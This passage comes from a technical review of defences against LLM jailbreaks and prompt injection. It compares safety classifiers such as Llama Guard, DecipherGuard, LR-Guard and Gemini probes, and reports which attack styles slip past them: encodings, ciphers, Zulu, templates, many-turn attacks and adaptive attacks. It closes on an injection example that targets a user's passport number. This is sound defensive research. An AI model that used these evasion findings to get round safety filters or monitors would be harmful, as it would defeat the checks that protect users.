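| LLM Self Defense | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 1.80 | 2.15 |

SafeDecoding adds little time because it uses the second model for only two tokens. The perplexity filter seems to make the model faster, probably because it answers some attacks with an instant stock refusal. Sixty of the 80 prompts in this test were attacks, so the ratios don't describe ordinary traffic.

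The ratios also depend on the length of the answers, because paraphrasing a prompt takes the same time however long the answer is. Paraphrasing added 80% to the response time on Vicuna here, but only 9% in the backtranslation experiments, where the average answer took about 40 seconds.

### Llama Guard's label and score

Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known openly available safety classifier. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to label text. They had 13,997 examples and kept a quarter for testing. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, another Llama model wrote the responses, and Meta's in-house red team labelled both.

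The classifier receives a list of harm categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's. It labels the text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that any unsafe text falls under. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. To train the classifier to follow the list it receives, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the relevant category from the list in a training example and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore adjust the list without retraining, but a harmful request that fits none of the listed categories will probably be labelled "safe".

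The probability that the classifier's first word is "unsafe" serves as a score. If it is 40%, an operator who goes by the likelier word lets the prompt through, while one who sets the threshold at 30% blocks it.

The dataset covered the six categories very unevenly. It had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning, but only 89 about self-harm and 166 about weapons, including biological and chemical weapons as part of that category.

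### Llama Guard on disguised prompts

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested a later, 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, and it flagged 72 of them. They then disguised each prompt in three ways. Llama Guard flagged 50% of the prompts when they were put in a template called SmartGPT, 20% when Code Chameleon embedded them in computer code, and 12% when they were written in Base64, a standard computer encoding. With 100 prompts behind each figure, the sampling error is at most about ten percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the falls. However, the test used only one attack of each style, so it is weak evidence about how Llama Guard handles other attacks of the same style.

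The same team ran a larger test in *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), applying ten attacks to 1,879 harmful prompts to produce 18,790 jailbreaks. Five of the attacks were templates, including DAN and DeepInception. Two used code, and the other three were Base64, a Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter along the alphabet) and translation into Zulu. Llama Guard 3 flagged 82% of the plain prompts and 57% of the disguised ones. The rate for OpenAI's moderation service fell further, from 77% to 39%.

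Llama Guard flagged 57% of the attack prompts overall, but its rate varied widely by attack. It flagged 2.6% of the Base64 prompts, 4.8% of the Caesar prompts and 33% of the Zulu prompts. The overall rate implies that it flagged about 76% of the prompts from the other seven attacks, only about five points below its rate on plain prompts, probably because most templates leave the harmful request in readable English. It could still have done badly on one of the seven, as it did on Code Chameleon in the smaller test.

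All these figures are detection rates. A prompt that the classifier misses succeeds as an attack only if the target model can decode it and then complies. The classifier may also have seen these attack styles in training. Yang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the claim that Llama Guard's training data contained no jailbreaks, but they tested Llama Guard 3, a later version.

### Three causes of a missed attack

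A classifier may miss an attack because its training data contained nothing similar, because it can't decode the disguised text, or because it scores the prompt as suspicious but below the threshold. Adding similar examples to the training data should fix the first problem, and decoding the text should fix the second. Lowering the threshold catches the borderline cases but also produces more false positives.

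*DecipherGuard* added a program that recognises text in Base64, Zulu or a Caesar cipher and converts it into English before the prompt reaches the classifier, Llama Guard. This raised Llama Guard's overall detection rate from 58% to 76% without retraining. If the whole gain came from those three disguises, their average detection rate rose from about 13% to about 75%, close to the 82% for plain prompts. Llama Guard could evidently recognise most of these requests once they were in English.

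The decoding added 38 milliseconds to a check that took 333, an increase of 11%. Trying every possible shift of the Caesar cipher accounted for nearly all of the added time. The program handles only the three formats it was written to decode, so an attacker can pick another one.

Fine-tuning Llama Guard on 940 jailbreaks raised detection further, to 92% without the decoder and 94% with it. But those jailbreaks came from the same ten attacks as the test prompts, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would detect an attack style left out of its training.

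The fine-tuning also seems to have increased false positives, although the paper says that its method reduces them. Yang and colleagues combine the detection rate $D$ and the false positive rate $F$ into a single score:

$$\sqrt{D\,(1-F)}.$$

Llama Guard alone scored 0.759 with $D = 0.577$, and the full system scored 0.964 with $D = 0.941$. Solving for $F$ gives roughly 0.1% for Llama Guard and 1.1% for the full system, so the full system wrongly blocks about 10,000 more requests per million harmless ones. With the decoder but no fine-tuning, $F$ stays at about 0.1%.

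The true figure may be higher than 1.1% for some users. The harmless test prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions, not from people writing in Zulu or pasting in encoded data. A classifier that flagged everything in Zulu would do well on this test while blocking everyone who writes in Zulu.

Both papers report only one threshold setting for Llama Guard, so the threshold's effect is harder to isolate. Llama Guard missed 28 undisguised prompts in the *AdaptiveGuard* test, and unreadable text can't explain those misses. The prompts' scores may have fallen just below the threshold, or Meta may define harm differently from the people who labelled the prompts. Detection rates at several thresholds would help to distinguish these explanations.

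### Retraining on a few examples of a new attack

If gaps in training coverage are inevitable, an operator can try to close each one soon after an attacker finds it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach with Llama Guard 2 in front of three target models, including GPT-4o. Their best method had four steps:

1. Collect one successful example of each new attack.
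2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at many different harmful requests.
3. Fine-tune the classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The six attacks included PAIR, ciphers and Crescendo, which gradually leads a conversation towards a harmful topic. After the classifier was retrained on one example of each attack, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts made with the same attacks and by 93.6% on unseen variants, such as Morse code after training on other ciphers. Because the threshold was reset in step 4, the improvement can't come simply from blocking more prompts of every kind.

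A 93.6% reduction is a good result, but it leaves 16 times as many successful attacks as a 99.6% reduction. The variants were closely related to attacks in the training data, so they are easier to defend against than a held-out attack style. Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, a list of text patterns, which did almost as well against the original attacks but lost much more of its effect against the variants.

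The running cost hardly changes, since the retrained classifier is the same size as before. However, somebody has to notice each new attack, and Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify harmful answers only after users have received them, so the first attackers succeed. The reported effect on harmless users is probably too favourable, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had most likely never been trained on WildChat before, so some of the improvement may reflect greater familiarity with that collection.

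#### Finding new attacks automatically

AdaptiveGuard tries to find the new attacks without waiting for a harmful answer. It is a classifier built on GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, with 137 million parameters. For each prompt $x$, it takes the model's internal representation $f(x)$ and measures the distance to the average representation $\mu_c$ of the safe training prompts, and then to that of the harmful ones:

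$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ adjusts for how much the representations normally vary in each direction. If a prompt lies further from both averages than 99% of the training prompts do, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and retrains on it.

In the test, this method flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks from ten attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure depends on the mix of test prompts, more than half of which were attacks. The results imply that the system flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly report about 35,000 of every million harmless requests as new attacks.

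Yang and colleagues retrained the classifier one prompt at a time on about 50 prompts from each attack, then tested it on 50 others from the same attack. It typically reached its best detection rate after two prompts, though it needed more for Base64 and Zulu. Each check took 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

However, Yang and colleagues avoided the hardest part of the problem by retraining only on flagged prompts that really were jailbreaks. Harmless prompts that the system had flagged by mistake never entered the training data, but a live service would need a person or another model to remove them. The tests on newly learnt attacks also contained no harmless prompts in the same format, so a classifier could get a perfect score by rejecting all Base64. That policy might be acceptable for the toll-road company's customer-service assistant that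 prompted the research, but not for a coding assistant.

### Classifiers that write out their reasoning

A classifier could analyse each prompt before labelling it, instead of learning each new attack. GuardReasoner, published in 2025, writes out this analysis. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares its F1 scores with those of other classifiers. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and runs from 0 to 100.

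On the WildGuardMix dataset, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 89.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 76.8. Written reasoning may explain little of that lead, because GuardReasoner's training data included WildGuardMix. WildGuard, a classifier that trained on the same dataset but writes no reasoning, scored 88.9.

Any benefit from written reasoning on unfamiliar data seems small and inconsistent. ARBITER, an earlier system from the same group, writes the best case that a prompt is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, then weighs the two. After training on AEGIS2.0, it scored 84.2 on WildGuardMix, about two points more than a classifier trained on the same data without written reasoning. But when trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS2.0, it scored 81.9, the same as WildGuard. ARBITER also took 9.8 seconds to check one prompt on a data-centre processor.

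#### Keeping the benefit without the text

LR-Guard, published in October 2026, is designed to keep the benefit of ARBITER's reasoning without the delay. It adds 32 learned tokens to the end of each prompt: 8 for a harmless interpretation of the prompt, 8 for a harmful one and 16 for weighing the two. The model processes them all in a single pass and then writes only its verdict. Islam and colleagues trained the model's activations at these tokens to resemble ARBITER's activations while it wrote the corresponding part of its reasoning.

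LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds per prompt, which made it 19.4 times faster than ARBITER, or 10.9 times faster when prompts were processed in batches of 50. Its F1 scores were within 1.5 points of ARBITER's on all nine combinations of training and test data, and higher on six. But when trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix, LR-Guard scored 82.9, keeping less than half of ARBITER's two-point lead over the classifier without written reasoning.

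A second component can reconstruct the missing reasoning for an operator who wants to inspect a decision. One person compared 100 reconstructions with ARBITER's originals and found that 72 preserved the meaning of all three parts. In 15 of the 100, the reconstructed conclusion didn't match the label LR-Guard gave, so an operator can't rely on the reconstructions to explain a refusal.

#### The same classifier on a different dataset

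Islam and colleagues also report error rates for each combination of training and test data. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the false positive rate and the second is the share of harmful prompts that LR-Guard missed.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 16 / 10 | 18 / 12 | 4 / 14 |
| WildGuardMix | 40 / 6 | 6 / 13 | 5 / 9 |
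| ToxicChat | 12 / 28 | 7 / 37 | 1 / 15 |

The version trained on WildGuardMix had a false positive rate of 6% on that dataset and 40% on AEGIS2.0. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 15% of harmful prompts on its own dataset and 37% on WildGuardMix. Applying a classifier to new data can thus have the same effect as raising or lowering its threshold. An F1 score can hide this because it doesn't count the harmless prompts that a classifier correctly lets through. The WildGuardMix version has an F1 of 82 on AEGIS2.0 despite its 40% false positive rate.

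Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harm, since each dataset defines it differently. An operator has the same problem with any third-party classifier, and needs labelled examples from the product's own traffic to choose a threshold. The table and the earlier finding that ordinary shuffling inflates the scores of linear probes are together a good reason to distrust a single benchmark result.

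LR-Guard did better on WildJailbreak, a separate collection, where it caught 96.7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts. Islam and colleagues describe this as a test outside the training domain, but it is weak evidence about how LR-Guard handles attack styles missing from its training data. The training dataset, WildGuardMix, already contained jailbreaks, and several of the same researchers created both datasets.

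### Probes on long inputs and conversations

New data can differ from training data in length as well as in topic or disguise. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing probe designs performed badly when inputs were much longer than those in training.

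The way a probe combines token scores may explain why length is a problem. Suppose a probe scores every token from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, and a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens that score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000, so the harmful passage barely affects the result. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless 100-token prompts and 63% of harmless 100,000-token prompts.

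Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe to handle long inputs. They also tested the probes on other changes likely to occur in a real product, including conversations with many turns and attacks adapted to the probes. A better design was not enough to handle all of these changes, and the probes also needed more varied training data. Gaps in the training data and a design unsuited to long text are therefore separate faults in probes, and each needs its own fix.

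Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for little computation. Google has since put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini. Probes are especially efficient for long conversations, because they don't have to reprocess the whole exchange after every turn.

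## Independent comparisons of many defences on the same attacks

Most of the tests described so far were run by the inventors of a defence, who chose the attacks, the rival defences and the settings. Five broader studies tested many defences against the same attacks. Their findings are mostly similar on which attack styles each defence misses but differ on which defence is best, partly because the studies score results differently.

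Wang, Ji and colleagues' *SoK* on guardrails is the only one of these studies to test prompt-altering defences, multi-step checks and trained safety classifiers together. They tested nine defences in 13 set-ups against nine attacks on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The study isn't fully independent, because several of the researchers invented SelfDefend, one of the defences tested.

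*PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences against 19 attacks on 49 target models. The defences included paraphrasing and voting but no trained safety classifier. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters against ten attacks on seven target models. Five of the filters read both the prompt and the answer. The target models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between defences are more informative than the success rates.

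The other two studies measure detection only and have no target model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia and colleagues, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that compares commercial and open safety classifiers with general language models asked whether a prompt is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) extended the comparison to 33 systems and also measured their delay and price.

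### Attack styles that got through

Paraphrasing stopped most role-play templates in Shen and colleagues' tests, a better result than in the early experiments on Vicuna. It cut the average success rate across the 49 models from 23% to 4% for AIM, a handwritten role-play template, and from 35% to 5% for random-search suffixes. It did little against fluent rewrites, whose meaning a paraphrase tends to preserve. The success rate fell from 8% to 7% for PAIR and from 20% to 15% for PastTense, which changes the grammar of a request.

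A defence in which a model checks for harm had a different weakness. It reduced PastTense's success rate to 6%, but random search still succeeded 15% of the time. Paraphrasing and checking might therefore work well together, although Shen and colleagues tested them separately.

How well a trained classifier works depends on what it learnt to recognise. Meta's Prompt Guard is a very small model trained on examples of attacks. In tests on Vicuna, Wang, Ji and colleagues found that it stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks collected from users and nearly all GCG suffixes. It made almost no difference to DrAttack, which splits a request into fragments, or to harmful requests in Bengali. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, cut the success rate of DrAttack from 78% to 15% and of the Bengali requests from 25% to 6%.

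Prompt Guard let through every Bengali prompt, and Llama Guard let through 95%. The success rate on Llama 3 still looks low with any classifier in place because the model itself refused almost all the Bengali requests. Only 4% succeeded with no defence. An operator who moved either classifier to a model that refuses less often would lose that protection.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that detectors depend on familiar patterns. LLM Guard, an open-source detector, did well against PAIR and fictional scenarios but caught none of the requests written in Base64 or hexadecimal code. Some detectors recognised a harmful request only when it came in a jailbreak template, and they also flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe in the same template.

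#### Checking the prompt or the answer

Wang, Ji and colleagues ran WildGuard and GuardReasoner both on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the answer. The better choice depended on the attack. The percentages below are attack success rates on Vicuna. The LLM-Fuzzer attack mutates handwritten templates.

- Against LLM-Fuzzer, WildGuard allowed 1% when it checked prompts and 41% when it checked answers. GuardReasoner allowed 4% and 48%.
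- Against DrAttack, WildGuard allowed 33% when it checked prompts and 9% when it checked answers. GuardReasoner allowed 15% and 4%.

A template is easiest to recognise in the prompt, but the fragments of a split request may look harmless until the target model combines them in its answer. This is a good reason to check both the prompt and the answer, as Xin and colleagues did. When CodeChameleon hid requests to GPT-4o in computer code, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts but 59% of the answers. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers, and flagged neither in 13% of cases.

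#### Conversations with many turns

The defences did worst against X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation and revise it as they go. On Vicuna, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against all 13 set-ups. The best defence on Llama 3 was GradientCuff, which measures how small changes to a prompt affect the target model's tendency to refuse. It still let through 64% of the attacks, and it lost its advantage on Vicuna, where it let through 93%. Checking the model's answer as well as the prompt didn't improve the results.

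Xin and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that filters can detect Crescendo, another many-turn attack, but the X-Teaming result is better evidence about such attacks. Llama Guard flagged about 95% of Crescendo inputs and OpenAI's service flagged 76%, almost the same as their rates on plain harmful requests (96% and 77%). The other four filters' rates were also nearly the same on both. This suggests that the filters received something close to the plain request, which a Crescendo attacker tries not to send. The two main filters flagged only 10% to 17% of the answers.

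### Small classifiers against general models

In tests run in January and February 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, with no further instructions. These models beat the specialised systems. The paper calls this a "bitter lesson", after the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. It also concludes that none of the five commercially deployed systems was good enough for high-stakes use.

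The comparison put some of the specialised systems at a disadvantage. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard are built to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, but the benchmark also scored them on plain harmful requests. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that this is fair because a deployed filter receives both kinds of input. They tested Llama Guard only on plain requests, where it did worse than the general models.

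Results were more mixed by June 2026, when Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised classifiers matched the best general models on undisguised harmful content, with both detecting 93% to 96% of it. General models still did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. But the specialised systems were typically about five times faster, and the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much.

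The jailbreak test is fairer than the one in BELLS because it applies the same disguises to harmless requests. Of the 720 original requests, 100 are harmless, so a detector that flags every Base64 string will produce false positives. The 13 techniques leave out multi-turn conversations and prompts optimised against a particular model. Waibl and colleagues exclude optimised prompts because a filter should recognise an attack whether or not it works on a given model.

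A general model may still answer a request that it can recognise as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues compared how models classified requests with how they responded when asked the same things directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on more than half. These figures include requests that a model classified as harmless but refused, so the models answered requests they considered harmful less often than the figures suggest. The inconsistency still helps explain why a separate check can add protection even when the same model does the checking.

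### Delay, price and false positives

Most defences in Wang, Ji and colleagues' test added no more than half a second to ordinary requests, but GuardReasoner was much slower and needed the most memory. False positive rates varied more than delays. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, the direct version of SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22%. WildGuard flagged over 10% when given only the prompt. It flagged under 5% when also given the answer, because the answer often shows that a question about a dangerous subject was innocent.

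Shen and colleagues counted tokens instead of seconds. Defences that vote over altered copies of a prompt used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model. Some defences lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. Paraphrasing gave the best balance of protection, token use and answer quality, at least when GPT-4o judged which attacks had succeeded.

Xin and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 7.2 seconds to check one request and its answer, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Checking with o3 cost about $9,600 per million requests. The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but its table gives them in seconds, which is the only plausible unit for o3.

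The same study paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a question about the history of bomb technology. In the test without jailbreaks, o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests, Llama Guard 6% and OpenAI's moderation service 5%. These rates would be far too high across all of a general chatbot's traffic, but few ordinary users ask about such topics.

### Results by defence

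The next table compares the three studies with target models. For Shen and colleagues and Wang, Ji and colleagues, "stopped" means that the defence cut the attack's success rate by at least two-thirds, and "missed" means that it cut the rate by a quarter or less. The results from Shen and colleagues are averages over 49 models, and those from Wang, Ji and colleagues are for Vicuna. Xin and colleagues report detection, so "stopped" means that the filter flagged the prompt or the answer in at least 90% of cases, and "missed" means that it flagged neither in at least a third of cases. Their results are for GPT-4o and exclude Crescendo. The table omits attacks that fall between the two thresholds.

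The false positive rates for Wang, Ji and colleagues are minimum values for OR-Bench, calculated from the study's normalised scores.

| Study | Defence | Stopped | Missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Paraphrase | Handwritten role-play, random-search suffixes | PAIR, PastTense, nested fiction | Moderate token use and loss of quality |
| Shen and colleagues | SemanticSmooth | Handwritten role-play, random-search suffixes | PAIR, TAP, changes of tense, nested fiction | Up to 5 times the tokens |
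| Shen and colleagues | Self-check | Changes of tense, most handwritten role-play | Nested fiction | Marked loss of quality |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | SmoothLLM | GCG suffixes | User-shared jailbreaks, AutoDAN, TAP, many-turn attacks | At least 11% false positives |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | SelfDefend, intent | User-shared jailbreaks, GCG, AutoDAN, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer, DrAttack | X-Teaming | Negligible delay, at least 8% false positives |
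| Wang, Ji and colleagues | Prompt Guard | User-shared jailbreaks, GCG, LLM-Fuzzer | TAP, DrAttack, Bengali, many-turn attacks | Negligible delay, at least 2% false positives |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | GuardReasoner on prompts | All single-message attacks tested | X-Teaming | Long delay, high memory use, at least 9% false positives |
| Xin and colleagues | OpenAI moderation | None | PAIR, TAP, random search, DrAttack, code, nested scenarios | 0.46 seconds, 5% false positives |
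| Xin and colleagues | Llama Guard | Random search, nested scenarios | PAIR | 0.03 seconds, 6% false positives |
| Xin and colleagues | o3 | All single-message attacks tested | None | 7.2 seconds, about 1 cent, 14% false positives |

### How the judge changes the ranking

Shen and colleagues scored the same answers with four judges, which gives unusually direct evidence of how much the choice of judge matters. Three were language models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B) that rated answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The fourth was a program that searched the start of each answer for stock phrases, mostly refusals.

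With GPT-4o as the judge, paraphrasing was the best defence, reducing the average attack success rate from 12% to 4%. With the program as the judge, paraphrasing was the second-worst of the nine defences and appeared to raise the success rate from 45% to 68%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by paraphrasing, the success rate was 0% with GPT-4o as the judge and 51% with the program.

This is probably because rewording sometimes removed the harmful part of a request, and the program counted the harmless answer as a successful attack. Such a judge gives an unfair advantage to defences that make the target model refuse more often. Much of the early evidence on defences came from such judges.

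The three language models all ranked paraphrasing first, but they disagreed about how dangerous the undefended models were. The average success rate without a defence was 12% according to GPT-4o, 9% according to Qwen and 5% according to Llama. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Shen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Pairs of language models scored between 0.41 and 0.45. The program and GPT-4o scored 0.13.

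Kappa is so low partly because the program was much more lenient than GPT-4o. On average, the program counted 43% of attacks as successes and GPT-4o counted 8%. Even if the program had accepted every answer that GPT-4o accepted, the two would have agreed on only 65% of answers. They would agree on about 56% by chance, so kappa could not have been much above 0.2.

The rule that only a 10 counts can also mislead, as it could in the backtranslation tests. The detection benchmarks need no judge, because the testers already know which prompts are harmful. But these benchmarks don't measure whether a missed prompt would have obtained a useful answer.

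### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Wang, Ji and colleagues combine five measures into one score: the attack success rate, the share of attacks that pass the defence, delay, memory use and false positives. They scale each measure from 0 for the worst defence to 1 for the best, then take the average. Prompt Guard has the highest score. GuardReasoner applied to prompts has the lowest, although it had the lowest attack success rate on both target models. The perplexity filter ranks above it despite providing no protection on Llama 3.

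GuardReasoner applied to answers ranks eleventh because delay and memory make up two-fifths of the score. If the average includes only the two measures of protection and the false positive rate, it moves to first place and Prompt Guard falls to the middle of the list. An operator with spare computing capacity and one running a model on a small server would be right to choose different defences, so a single ranking is of little use to either.

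BELLS has a similar problem. Its score gives a quarter of the weight to detecting disguised attacks, a quarter to detecting plain harmful requests and half to avoiding false positives. If $D_a$ and $D_p$ are the two detection rates and $F$ is the false positive rate, the score is

$$0.25\,D_a + 0.25\,D_p + 0.5\,(1-F).$$

A detector that catches 90% of each kind of attack and wrongly flags 20% of harmless prompts scores 0.85. One that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% scores about 0.80. The benchmark would therefore rank the first detector higher, even though it would block 200,000 of every million harmless requests.

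The harmless prompts in BELLS are also easy, and the score leaves out borderline requests. A commenter on the post announcing the benchmark objected that prompted language models often find far-fetched reasons to call a request harmful, which easy prompts wouldn't reveal. The commenter also objected to the extra computation needed for a model to monitor itself. Mariaccia and colleagues replied that using a smaller model from the same family might add only about 10% to the computation, but they hadn't tested this.

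Xin and colleagues' main measure is the *pass rate*, the share of attacks in which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer, even if the target model refused. DeepInception, for example, never succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, yet it had a pass rate of 27% with OpenAI's moderation service. Comparing pass rates with attack success rates, as the paper does, can therefore make a filter look worse than it is.

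The same paper charts a more useful figure for Mistral-7B, the share of attacks that fooled both the target model and the input filter. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another scenario, fooled both in 53% of attacks when the filter was OpenAI's service, 10% when it was Llama Guard and 2% when it was o3. For DrAttack, the shares were 38%, 15% and 0%. The output filter would stop some of the remaining attacks.

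### Other reasons for the disagreement

The same classifier can produce opposite results in different tests. Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt in Xin and colleagues' test, but in Wang, Ji and colleagues' test it had few false positives and let through 94% of the prompts that TAP generated against Llama 3. Prompt Guard has separate labels for jailbreaks and injected instructions, so the two teams may have counted different labels as detections. If so, neither result shows how the classifier performs at a setting an operator would want.

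LLM-Fuzzer could send up to 200 queries for each harmful request, whereas each jailbreak in the user-shared collection got one try. Even a small chance of success per try can add up over 200 queries, so holding LLM-Fuzzer to a 1% success rate on Vicuna is more impressive for WildGuard than the same rate against a fixed prompt. In a small extra test, Xin and colleagues also let TAP check its answers against OpenAI's moderation service, and TAP's success rate rose from 28% to 88%.

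When an attack writes new prompts on each run, its success rate can vary a great deal by chance. Wang, Ji and colleagues found that TAP succeeded 53% of the time against undefended Vicuna and 83% against Vicuna with a perplexity filter. The filter had let through every prompt, so it can't have caused the difference. Smaller gaps between defences against TAP may also be due to chance, especially since the test used only 100 harmful requests.

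SmoothLLM raises the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 24% to 30%, but all of the increase comes from ActorAttack, a set of prepared many-turn attacks whose success rate jumps from 23% to 89%. Without ActorAttack, the average is about 23% with SmoothLLM and 24% without it. Wang, Ji and colleagues note that SmoothLLM mainly protects against suffixes, but this would explain a lack of improvement, not a large rise. Vicuna shows almost the same jump, so the cause may be the way the test applied SmoothLLM to conversations.

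## Tests in which the attack is adapted to the defence

Most of the success rates reported so far come from fixed attacks, which can overstate a defence's robustness but can't understate it. If $D(A)$ is the defence success rate against an attack $A$, the rate that matters against an attacker who knows the defence is

$$\min_{A} D(A) \;\le\; D(A_{\text{fixed}}).$$

Testing a defence against a fixed set of published jailbreaks gives only an upper limit on how well it protects against someone who designs a new one, however large the set is.

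### What stays the same in an adapted test

A fair adapted test keeps the target model, the defence and its threshold, the harmful requests and the judge, and changes only the attack.

Testers don't always run fixed and adapted attacks on the same cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under adapted ones. But to save computation, it tested the adapted attacks on only 40 cases, which it describes as a vulnerable subset, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks. Some of the increase may therefore come from using cases that were easier to attack.

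The attacker's access also affects the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes three levels: white-box access, access to the final reply along with scores or probabilities, and access to the final reply alone. Many of the tests described here gave the attacker more access than an ordinary customer of a closed model, who usually sees only the reply.

### Forbidding the word "purple"

A jailbreak test may find a failure because the defence is weak or because the definition of harm is vague. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* removes the second possibility with the artificial rule that an answer is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

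The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each to avoid it. The trained models avoided the word on every test question, but at most 3.5% of the time when the researchers added optimised suffixes to the questions.

The next test put a defence in front of the trained models. The table gives the defence success rate, which is the percentage of answers without the forbidden word. Llama-IT is an early Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

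| Target model | Defence | Natural prompts | Fixed suffixes | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | Paraphrase | 100 | 100 | 10.2 |
| Llama-IT | Perplexity filter | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna | Paraphrase | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Vicuna | Perplexity filter | 100 | 100 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 | Paraphrase | 100 | 99.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 | Perplexity filter | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |

The attacker had the target models' parameters and knew which defence was in place. The attacker beat the paraphraser without any new optimisation, by writing a prompt with the paraphraser in mind. Against the perplexity filter, almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than every harmless question, so any threshold low enough to block them would also have blocked all the harmless questions.

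The same study shows why a held-out test can't replace an adapted one. The researchers trained the models further on ten suffixes, and the retrained models then resisted all ten new suffixes that the same algorithm had found on the versions before this training. When the algorithm searched for suffixes against the retrained models, the defence success rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, concludes that testers need both kinds of test to tell a broad improvement from one that only stops particular attacks.

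In one respect, the Purple Problem understates the protection that paraphrasing gives, because a paraphraser has no reason to refuse a question about purple. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the paraphraser sometimes refused to reword harmful requests.

In another respect, the problem is too easy, because a program that searches each answer for "purple" enforces the rule perfectly, and nobody can write such a program for weapons instructions. To show how much a filter depends on its definition of harm, the researchers used the classifier that judges answers in a standard jailbreak benchmark to filter answers to reading-comprehension questions. It rejected 64.3% of one model's answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8. Checking the answer avoids the weaknesses of checking the prompt only if the checker can tell what is harmful.

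### Google's tests of paraphrasing

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests on a more recent target model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, of paraphrasing as a defence against prompt injection. For example, a user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Another model paraphrases the retrieved text before Gemini reads it.

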